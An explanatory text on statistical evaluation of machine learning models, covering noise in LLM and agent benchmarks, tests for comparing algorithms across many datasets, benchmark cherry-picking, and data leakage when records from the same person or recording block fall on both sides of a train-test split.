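### Sampled answers and sampled questions

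Run noise is easy to separate from item noise in language models, because a model can answer the same question many times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses "prediction noise" for the variation between answers to one question and "data noise" for the variation that comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

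Rerunning a benchmark measures only the prediction noise. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another always gets the same 52 right. Reruns would show no noise. But if the questions are a random sample, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, and a 2-point lead is too small to show which model is better. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports that one model's scores varied by less than half a point (one standard deviation) over three runs at temperature 0. It also warns against using this figure to compare models, because it excludes the noise from the choice of items. Prediction noise alone is the right measure only if the goal is to do well on these particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

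Wang's main example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference depends on the analysis:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
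| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, average of many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging repeated answers removes the prediction noise, and pairing removes much of the data noise, as it did for the two X-ray models. Doing both helps far more than doing either alone, because each leaves the other kind of noise in place. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeating answers is especially worthwhile.

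They still have diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the case in which the probability of a right answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, so with $K$ answers per question the total is

$$\frac1n\left(\frac1{12}+\frac1{6K}\right).$$

Sampling two answers per question reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning, one can use the probability it assigns to the right answer instead of sampling.

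The same subtraction works for the coding agents. One of them solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Its total standard error for a single run is $\sqrt{0.344\times0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks contributes $\sqrt{2.1^2-1.5^2}\approx1.5$ points. Averaging more runs can't bring the standard error below this 1.5-point contribution.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. In the example above, a model that always gives its most likely answer to a true/false question always answers the same half of the questions correctly. The data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one sampled answer, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The temperature can also change what the model is able to do. In one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested,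 DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

With only a few runs, the answers to individual questions give a better estimate of prediction noise than the total scores do. Five runs on 100 questions give only five totals but 100 sets of five answers. Wang simulates this case with coin flips and finds that the estimate from individual questions has a variance about 500 times smaller. The method assumes that the noise on one question is independent of the noise on the others. This is true of separately sampled answers but not of training seeds, which can make a model better or worse on many questions at once.

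Evaluation seeds may break the assumption too. *Fewer Steps, Better Plans* (2026) tested robot navigation models on 500 scenes and constructed comparisons whose true difference was zero, so about 5% should have been significant. When two runs of the same model were compared, 3 of 90 comparisons were significant. When the gap between two models was compared across seeds, 9 of 24 were significant on one dataset. All of these comparisons came from only three seeds, so the counts suggest a problem but don't reliably show how often it occurs.

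### Questions that belong together

Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, or translate the same question into many languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ of group $c$, $\bar s$ the average score, and $n$ the number of questions. Then

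$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

The sum covers all pairs of questions from the same group. A pair adds to it if both scores are above average or both below, and subtracts from it otherwise. If the questions in a group are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

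Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions that belong together | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | Same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is three times as large as the unclustered one, so the benchmark is about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. The correction makes little difference on RACE-H, which also groups its questions by passage. Its size depends on how strongly the answers within a group agree, which can only be determined from the data.

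If all groups have $m$ members and any two members of a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. In the earlier example with four X-rays per patient, $m=4$ and $\rho=1$, so the variance grew by a factor of 4 and the margin of error doubled. The same formula applies to runs that share a seed. The experiment on agents' notes ran five language models with each of nine seeds, and results for the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. The factor is 3.75, so the 45 runs were only as informative as 12 independent ones. Adding a sixth model would hardly have helped, because each seed can provide only as much information as about one and a half independent runs, however many models use it.

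### One agent on one task

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, which evens out much of the luck in an agent's results. A company that uses an agent for one job of its own doesn't have this advantage. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports how much the results of such a job vary. The researchers gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, asked them to improve it, and tested each final version on a million unseen flights. In the main experiment, they combined three agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same conditions.

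The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 in AUC, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger language model raised the AUC by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors with about 150 runs of each model. Even so, when single runs were compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

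These figures come from a single task, and an agent's results may be much steadier on an easier one. A company may not need to know which agent is best. It can instead run one agent three times, reject any result that breaks the rules of the task, and keep the one with the best score on separate validation data. This raises the median AUC on the unseen flights by 0.0081 over a single run, almost as much as switching to the larger model would.

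## Does winning on a set of benchmark datasets carry over to others?

An algorithm that wins on many well-chosen benchmark datasets will probably also win on average over similar ones, but it can still lose on any particular new dataset. Dietterich called the question of which algorithm will do better in new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning", and running more splits or seeds on the same few datasets can't answer it.

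### Why the number of datasets matters most

Suppose a researcher compares algorithms A and B on $D$ datasets, with $K$ splits of each. B's advantage on split $k$ of dataset $j$ is

$$d_{jk}=\mu+b_j+e_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is B's average advantage over the whole population of datasets. The term $b_j$ is the amount by which dataset $j$ favours B more or less than average, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and $e_{jk}$ is the noise of a single split, with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The overall average contains $D$ values of $b$ and $DK$ values of $e$. If they are all independent, its variance is

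$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{DK}.$$

With $\sigma_b=2$ points and $\sigma_w=1$ point, this gives:

| Design | Training runs per algorithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 datasets, 1 split each | 10 | 0.71 points |
| 10 datasets, 4 independent repeats each | 40 | 0.65 points |
| 10 datasets, unlimited independent repeats | No limit | 0.63 points |
| 40 datasets, 1 split each | 40 | 0.35 points |

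Repeats shrink only the second term, which is already small here. Real splits help even less because they reuse the same examples, which makes their results correlated. If the correlation equals the test share, as in Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, then with a 20% test share the standard error for ten datasets can't fall below 0.65 points, however many repeats are run. Eve and colleagues recommend repeated splitting only for single datasets and note that comparisons across datasets need other statistics.

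Detecting a true average advantage of 1 point with 80% probability takes about 39 datasets with one split each, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section. Few studies have that many. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* reports that most studies of methods on real data use only one or a few datasets. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) says that even dedicated comparison studies often stop at 10 to 15, "which is probably not enough". With 15 datasets and the spread assumed here, B's true advantage would have to be about 1.6 points for the same 80% chance of detection.

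Even if B's average advantage is known exactly, it is a weak guide to the result on a single new dataset. If the advantage is normally distributed across datasets with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 points, B is better on only 69% of them. Testing on a thousand datasets would give a more precise estimate of this percentage but wouldn't raise it.

### One number per dataset

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommends reducing the results on each dataset to one score per algorithm and treating the number of datasets as the sample size. Splits then serve only to make each score reliable. The overlap between training sets, which causes many false positives in tests on a single dataset, isn't a problem here because the test doesn't use the spread between splits. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) does the same,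 averaging 15 results for each dataset and testing only the eight averages.

Demšar advises against a t-test on these scores for three reasons. A gain of one point may mean something different on an easy dataset than on a hard one. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test requires the score differences to be normally distributed, and there are too few datasets to check whether they are. A single extreme dataset can also distort the result.

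The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids most of this by using the order of the differences instead of their sizes. Demšar's example compares the decision-tree program C4.5 with a version that tunes the minimum number of training examples in each end branch. The table lists the 14 datasets by the size of the difference in AUC, ignoring its sign:

| Dataset | Gain from tuning | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
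| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive method choice | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheumatism | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

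Differences of equal size share their average rank. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which tuning helped, and separately those on which it hurt. Split the ranks of the zero differences evenly between the two sums. This gives 93 and 12.
2. If tuning made no difference, each rank would be equally likely to end up in either sum, and both would be about 52.5.
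3. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so 12 is significant.

The test still assumes that the differences are independent and symmetrically distributed. The sign test doesn't assume symmetry because it only counts wins. With the ties split evenly, tuning wins on 11 of the 14 datasets. This is significant according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

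Some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on an individual dataset. Demšar objects that an algorithm could win on all of 1,000 datasets without any single win being significant. This method would count none of those wins, even though luck could explain any one of them but not all 1,000.

Demšar also made a thousand random draws of ten datasets from a collection of 40 and ran each test on every draw. The Wilcoxon test found a difference more often than the t-test in almost all cases. This doesn't prove that the Wilcoxon test was right more often, since nobody knows which differences were real. Different draws often gave different results, so Demšar recommends using as many suitable datasets as possible.

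### More than two algorithms

For several algorithms, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks them on each dataset and compares their average ranks $R_j$. With $k$ algorithms and $D$ datasets, the statistic is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12D}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

On the same 14 datasets, the untuned C4.5 had an average rank of 3.14. Tuning the branch size gave 2.00, tuning another setting gave 2.89, and tuning both gave 1.96. The statistic for these ranks is 9.28, above the 5% threshold of 7.81, so the four versions probably don't all perform equally well.

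It is harder to establish which versions differ. In a follow-up test of all six pairs, two versions differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 1.25 apart, and the largest gap is 1.18. If the researcher had planned only to compare each tuned version with the untuned one, a gap of 1.16 would be enough, and tuning both settings would count as a significant improvement. García and Herrera (2008) propose more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

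### The Bayesian alternative

Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, want researchers to stop using significance tests altogether. They object that two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data just because they planned different comparisons. They also argue that no two algorithms have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough datasets even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

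Their tests estimate the probabilities of three outcomes instead: a practical advantage for one algorithm, a practical advantage for the other, or practical equivalence, which they define as a difference of less than one percentage point. They compared five algorithms on 54 datasets, using ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on each. AODE and HNB are refinements of naive Bayes, and J48 is a decision tree. Four of the ten comparisons show how the two approaches differ:

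| Comparison | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 0.000001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| J48 and a variant of J48 | Below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AODE and HNB | 0.65 | 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.46 | 23% | 0.4% | 77% |

The two versions of J48 differ significantly, but by too little to matter. AODE and HNB are practically equivalent, but their p-value of 0.65 can't show this. Naive Bayes and J48 have a similarly high p-value because it is uncertain which is better more often, even though they usually differ by more than a point.

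The Bayesian signed-rank test gives the datasets random weights 150,000 times. Each time, it calculates how often the average difference on a pair of datasets falls into each of the three ranges and records the most common range. So 90% is the probability that a practical advantage for AODE is the most common outcome, not the probability that AODE will win on the next dataset. AODE was ahead by more than a point on 24 of the 54 datasets, behind by more than a point on three, and within a point on the other 27. Its median lead was 0.7 points, but three datasets on which it led by 10 to 17 points raised the average to 1.9.

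Benavoli and colleagues prefer a second, slower method that uses the results of the individual splits directly. It is a version of the two-level model from the start of this section, with a separate noise level for each dataset and an adjustment for the correlation between splits. It also pulls the datasets' estimates towards the overall average, which makes them more accurate.

Both the Wilcoxon test and its Bayesian replacements treat the datasets as independent draws from one population. If the researcher picked datasets that favour B, a Bayesian analysis will be just as wrong as a p-value.

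### What a random sample of datasets would require

To draw a random sample of datasets, a researcher would first need to define a population, such as all the prediction problems that hospitals will face next year. They would also need a list of its members and a rule for drawing from that list, chosen before seeing any results. A researcher could define the population and choose the rule, but no such list exists, and public collections contain only the datasets that people were able and willing to share.

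Benchmark collections also contain related datasets. The 54 that Benavoli and colleagues used include three variants of an artificial puzzle called the Monk's problems, three variants of a solar-flare dataset and two of a dataset about squash. An algorithm that does well on one variant will probably do well on the others. The formula for grouped questions from the previous section applies here. If 50 datasets came in ten families of five, and the differences within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average difference would be three times as large as if the datasets were unrelated. The 50 datasets would be about as informative as 17 unrelated ones.

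### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, recalculated several leaderboards using only some of their tasks. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Across these subsets, six of the more than 55 models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top threes. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they list. They also ranked seven reinforcement-learning methods on each of 46 Atari games. These rankings had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

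Some of this reshuffling may be due to near-ties. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the same architecture, and when scores are close, small changes can produce a new winner. But claims of a new best model are usually based on differences this small.

Choosing datasets after seeing the results can distort a comparison much more. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates this with a deliberately bad method for classifying time series, which deletes the first quarter of every series and then compares the rest in the standard way. The method does worse than the standard one over the whole archive, but the paper lists twenty datasets on which it wins every time. A sign test on these twenty wins would give a p-value of about 0.000002. Such datasets are easy to find, since in an archive of 85, two equally good methods would each win on about 42 by chance. As the paper points out,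 an outsider can't tell whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that with four well-chosen datasets, a common number in that field, 46% of the models it examined could be presented as the best and 77% as among the top three. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) similarly warns that questionable research practices can make any method look superior on simulated data.

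One partial remedy is for people without a favourite method to run the comparison. *On the role of benchmarking data sets and simulations* (2022) adopts a definition under which a comparison is neutral if the article is about the comparison itself and doesn't introduce a new method, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they design and evaluate the study rationally. Another partial remedy is a fixed suite of datasets, so that researchers don't choose their own.

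### How TabArena chose its datasets

TabArena is a benchmark for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as patient records. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, started with the 1,053 datasets in 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They required, among other things, that each dataset

- contain a real prediction task that nobody had constructed just for testing algorithms,
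- appear only once in the suite,
- have between 500 and 250,000 training examples, and
- suit a random split, which excludes data with a time order or several records per person.

Software could check only the size limits and the duplicates. People judged the other criteria and published their notes on each dataset so that others can dispute their decisions. Few datasets from the earlier benchmarks passed. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in TabZilla, a widely used suite, did.

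This procedure has the defined population and fixed rule that a random sample needs, but the population is the datasets that benchmark designers had already used, not all prediction problems. TabArena keeps every eligible dataset from that population, so it is closer to a census of good public datasets than to a sample of the problems people face at work. Erickson and colleagues call the collection representative but acknowledge that their strict criteria left few datasets and that more would add diversity and statistical power. They plan to keep updating the benchmark, although *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) still describes it as having 51 tasks.

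TabArena runs three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and three times on larger ones, because chance has a larger effect on small datasets.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for a small set of datasets that ranks algorithms in the same order as a large collection does. Using the small set saves computing time, but if the large collection is unrepresentative, the small set will be too.

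### Is there a population of datasets at all?

In *Against the "One Method Fits All Data Sets" Philosophy*, Strobl and Leisch (2022) reject the search for an overall winner because they think it rests on unwarranted assumptions. They argue that researchers should instead ask which method works best for which kind of data.

Suppose method B beats method A by 3 points on every small dataset and loses by 1 point on every large one. In a suite with equal numbers of both, B's average advantage is 1 point. If only a quarter of the datasets are small, the advantage is zero, and if a tenth are, B loses by 0.6 points on average. The average mainly reflects the proportion of small datasets in the suite, so it doesn't help someone who already knows the size of their own dataset.

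In the evenly mixed suite, B's advantage has a standard deviation of 2 points between datasets, the same as in the two-level example. The variation that looked random there could therefore come entirely from dataset size, in which case reporting the two sizes separately would remove it. With five datasets of each size and one split per dataset, the standard error for each size would be 0.45 points, compared with 0.71 for the average of all ten.

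TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, accepts at most 10,000 training examples and 500 columns. In TabArena's first results, it beat the other methods by a large margin on the 33 datasets within those limits. It can't run on the other 18, so a single ranking over all 51 would obscure that lead.

Reporting by type also has problems. Dividing 51 datasets into six types leaves eight or nine in each, and the advantage may still vary a lot within a type. A researcher who chooses the types after seeing the results can cherry-pick types, just as others cherry-pick datasets. Choosing them beforehand prevents this but requires a good guess about which features matter.

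Each type of dataset is also a population with no complete list to sample from, but the assumption that new datasets resemble the tested ones is easier to defend for "small tables of patient records" than for "datasets" in general. An overall average can still help someone who has to choose one default algorithm for many unknown problems, such as the developer of a software package. Someone with a single problem and enough data can use the benchmark to pick a few candidates and then compare them on their own data.

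## What happens when records of the same person fall on both sides?

A model can then score well by recognising people instead of the condition it should detect. Its test score measures how well it does on people who were also in the training set, which is usually better than it will do on new people. In one study of brain recordings the difference was 47 percentage points, while in some other data it was close to zero.

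### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Suppose the developer shuffles the 10,000 X-rays in the full archive, four from each of 2,500 patients, and trains on 80% of them. For any test image, each of the patient's other three images has about a 20% chance of being in the test set too. The chance that all three are there is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of cases, the training set contains at least one more image of the same patient. With $m$ records per person and a training share of $p$, this probability is

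$$1-(1-p)^{m-1}.$$

Even with only two records per person it is 80%.

An extreme case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the images contain no trace of the disease and reveal only who the patient is, so that two images of one patient always look more alike than images of two different patients. A fair coin has decided, once for each patient, whether all four images carry the label "pneumonia". A nearest-neighbour model is then right whenever the training set contains another image of the patient, and half the time otherwise:

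$$0.992\times1+0.008\times0.5=0.996.$$

If the developer splits by patient instead, the model can only copy a stranger's label, and its accuracy is 50%.

No test image was in the training set, and the 99.6% would barely change with each new shuffle. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating a split at the wrong level makes the score more stable without making it valid. The unbiasedness argument fails at its second step because, once the training set is fixed, a test image is no longer drawn from the same population as the next new patient's X-ray.

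In real data, a patient's label can change from one record to the next. If two images of the same patient have the same label with probability $q$, the model's accuracy under the random split is $0.992q+0.004$. With $q=0.7$ that is about 70%, and with $q=0.5$ it is 50%, because knowing the patient no longer helps. So this kind of leakage should be worst for permanent conditions.

### From chest X-rays to blood cells

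The best-known case is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which trained a neural network to detect pneumonia and 13 other conditions on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The first version split the images at random, with 80% for training. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) reports that a member of the research community noticed the leak, and that a corrected version soon followed with no patient on both sides. The average AUC over the 14 conditions was 0.842 in the first version and 0.841 in the corrected one. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the proportions of the split changed as well, but the leak can't have mattered much. A likely reason is that many findings on a chest X-ray come and go, so recognising a patient isn't enough to know what a new image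 shows.

Three other studies ran the same algorithm under both kinds of split.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell apart six activities: sitting, standing, lying down, walking, climbing stairs and descending stairs. They used 10,299 phone-sensor records from 30 people, each covering 2.56 seconds.

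In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reused two network designs, unchanged, from published studies that had split their data by segment. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One network had to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Each person contributed five minutes of recording, cut into about 150 two-second segments. The other network had to detect epileptic seizures in 1.5-second segments from 14 patients.

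In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) classified single blood cells as leukaemic or normal, using 10,661 images from 73 people. A neural network trained on everyday photographs turned each image into a list of numbers, and two standard algorithms, LightGBM and a support vector machine, learned from those lists.

| Task | People | Measure | Split by record | Split by person |
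|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors | 30 | Accuracy | About 98% | About 93% |
| Alzheimer's from EEG | 98 | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures from EEG | 14 | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Leukaemia, LightGBM | 73 | AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| Leukaemia, support vector machine | 73 | AUC | 0.916 | 0.878 |

The Alzheimer's result closely resembles the coin-flip example. Each person's diagnosis is the same in all 150 of their segments, and EEG differs recognisably from person to person, so the network could score well by recognising the person. It apparently learned nothing that carried over to new people. Recognising the patient isn't enough to detect seizures, because every patient contributed segments with and without a seizure. The score still fell by 14 points, perhaps because the network had learned what each patient's seizures look like, or because segments of one seizure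 were on both sides of the split.

The phone data have no fixed label per person either. Everyone did all six activities, so the random split leaked each person's way of moving. With data from only two people, the error was 27% when the forest trained on one and was tested on the other, but still about 2% under the random split. A developer who looked only at the random split would see no benefit from recruiting more people, although 28 more participants and more training folds reduced the error on new people to about 7%.

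For the leukaemia images, Albzour considers the gap of 0.04 a conservative estimate. The network that described the cells had its parameters fixed during training, so it couldn't adapt to the staining or texture of individual patients' samples. A network trained on the cells might show a larger gap, but Albzour didn't test this.

The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compared six families of models on 121 children. Models that used hand-designed features lost more than 24 points of accuracy when the data were split by child, while a small neural network still reached 72.7%. A random split can therefore mislead a developer about both which algorithm to choose and how well it performs.

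### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to separate the ingredients. Each record consisted of ten numbers, and each number was a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{value}=a\cdot\text{disease}+b\cdot\text{person}+c\cdot\text{record}+d\cdot\text{common part}.$$

The disease part is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, the person part is specific to each individual and never changes, the record part changes from one record to the next, and the common part is the same for everyone. The simulations included 4 to 32 people with 100 records each, and the true error was measured on ten additional people.

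Increasing $b$, which makes people more distinctive, made new people much harder to diagnose, so the error under a split by person rose. With few people in the data, the error under a random split hardly changed, because the forest's training data already reflected nearly everyone's peculiarities. The error under the split by person stayed close to the true error throughout. The gap between the errors under the two splits shrank as the number of people grew, since ten features distinguish people less easily in a large group than in a small one, but it was still present with 32 people.

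Rosenblatt and colleagues used four datasets of brain scans to predict young people's age, attention problems and reasoning-test scores from the connections between brain regions. They measured success by the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values. To imitate repeated records, they entered 20% of the participants twice. In a dataset of about 600 people, this raised $r$ for attention problems by 0.28, from 0.01. For age, which the scans predict well ($r=0.80$), it raised $r$ by only 0.04. A leaky split inflates results most when the real signal is weak, because a model that already predicts well has little to gain from recognising duplicates.

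Having relatives on both sides of the split causes a weaker form of the same problem. Siblings have similar brains and often similar traits, so a brother in the training set gives some information about a sister in the test set. Ignoring families changed $r$ by at most 0.02 in the full datasets, but most participants had no relatives in the data (5,868 of 7,969 in the largest dataset). When Rosenblatt and colleagues kept only that dataset's 563 pairs of twins, splitting them at random without keeping pairs together raised $r$ by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for each of the other two outcomes. These increases are still small, but all of the models were fairly simple, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more susceptible because such networks can memorise more.

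These figures are averages over many splits. In samples of 100 people, the difference between a single cross-validation that ignored families and one that kept each family together ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 for the reasoning test. If a developer with so little data tries each kind of split once, the difference between the two results will mostly be due to chance.

### Recordings made in blocks

Leakage can also come from records that one person produced within the same few minutes. In one experiment, six people looked at 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of objects while an EEG recorded their brain activity. Each person saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a 25-second block before moving on to the next kind. A neural network trained on 80% of the data identified the kind of object from the EEG signal with a reported accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

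Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, suspected that the network was recognising the block. EEG signals drift slowly, for example as the skin or the person's alertness changes, so two moments in the same block resemble each other whatever is on the screen. They reanalysed the published data and made new recordings of one person:

| Data | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
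| Original recordings, original split | Kind of object | 93.7% |
| Original recordings, slow components filtered out | Kind of object | About 30% |
| Original recordings, tested on a person left out of training | Kind of object | About 3% |
| New recordings, kinds mixed within each block | Kind of object | At chance |
| New recordings, kinds mixed within each block | An arbitrary number for each block | Near perfect |

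Brains differ, so the failure on a new person is not decisive by itself, but the last two rows are stronger evidence. With mixed photographs, classifiers could not predict the kind of object but easily predicted a meaningless block number. Li and colleagues also got 92.9% on the original data from a single millisecond of signal, chosen at random while the photograph was visible. A brain's response to an image unfolds over time, so one random instant should contain far less information about the image than the whole response.

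The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83% accuracy, and reported about 50% after proper filtering, but denied that drift explains the rest. They argued that a network relying on drift should be able to assign the ten-second blank-screen periods between blocks to a neighbouring block, and theirs did so only slightly better than chance. They attributed Li and colleagues' result to analysing one person at a time and to running sessions of more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, which would leave participants inattentive and make drift dominant.

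Drift may therefore have been weaker in the original recordings than in the new ones. But the 50% still comes from a split in which every test photograph has neighbours from its own block in the training set. When Palazzo and colleagues showed the photographs in mixed order, they too found accuracy at chance. They attribute this to mixed presentation producing weaker brain signals. They may be right, but neither team has shown that a network can identify the kind of object from brain signals when the block doesn't reveal it.

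In the original data, each person saw each kind of object in only one block, so holding out a block removes that kind from the person's training data. No split within a person can therefore separate the effect of the object from the effect of the block. To separate them, the experimenter has to make new recordings with the photographs mixed, or with each kind shown in several separate blocks.

The same leak occurs in software that uses EEG to work out which of two voices a listener is following. The listener usually follows one voice for a whole trial, so the software can get the answer by recognising the trial. *CoupleFlow* (2026) found that testing on the last tenth of each trial, after training on the rest, inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Holding out whole trials but letting the same stories appear on both sides inflated it by at most 2.0 points. In one of the datasets, the EEG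 showed no detectable response to the sound, so the high accuracy could only have come from the split.

A block effect sometimes shows up in a model's errors. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a network trained to read imagined handwriting from EEG often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, which don't look especially alike. If the participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the blocks for those letters were next to each other in time. In *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), the test images of each category came directly after the training images. Accuracy was clearly highest on the first few test images and then levelled off, which suggests that the model had partly learned when the EEG was recorded.

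### Is a split by person always right?

Max Little, who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper, objected to their advice to split by person. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his objection, a commentary by Gaël Varoquaux, who had also reviewed the paper, and a reply by Saeb's team.

Little's main objection is that records can cluster by person and still be i.i.d. This happens if each record is produced by picking a person at random and then picking one of that person's possible records at random. A random split of such data is valid, while a split by person gives training and test sets with different distributions. In his example of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, each person's values for one voice feature differed significantly from everyone else's. But successive recordings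 of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06, so he saw no dependence that a split by person would need to remove.

The mathematics is correct, but only for a fixed pool of people. The coin-flip X-rays fit Little's model too, and 99.6% is the right forecast if the next image comes from one of the same 2,500 patients, but a new patient is outside that pool. The low correlation doesn't make the forecast valid for new patients either, because it measures whether one recording predicts the next *after* subtracting the person's own average. A new patient's average is still unknown, and in that case the person's recordings are strongly dependent, just as a pacemaker on one X-ray makes a pacemaker on the patient's next X-ray very likely.

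A future patient will be missing from the training data, so the test should leave out whole people too. Little also argues that removing a whole person makes the score too low, because it takes away part of the pattern that the model needs. The score will be a bit too low if the final model trains on more people than the tested model did.

He is right that a split by person doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the sick ones, a model can detect age instead of illness, and it will do so equally well on new participants from the same study. In Brookshire and colleagues' data, the people with Alzheimer's averaged ten years older than the comparison group. Even if the network had scored 80% under the split by person, it might still have been detecting age.

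In their reply, Saeb's team point out that with a small random split, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They say they would bet against any start-up built on such results.

Varoquaux's commentary resolves most of the dispute with one rule, that the split should depend on what data the model will have when someone uses it. If the model has to work for new people, the test should average over people who aren't in the training set. If it will follow a known patient, the training set should include that patient's past records. Saeb's team add that even then a random split of the records is wrong, because it lets the model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones.

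| Intended use | Split |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing new patients | All records of a person on the same side |
| Diagnosing people unrelated to those in the data | All members of a family on the same side |
| Following known patients | Each patient's earlier records for training, later ones for testing |
| Recognising a mental state in a new recording | Whole blocks or sessions on the same side |
| Labelling the rest of a partly labelled archive | Random records |

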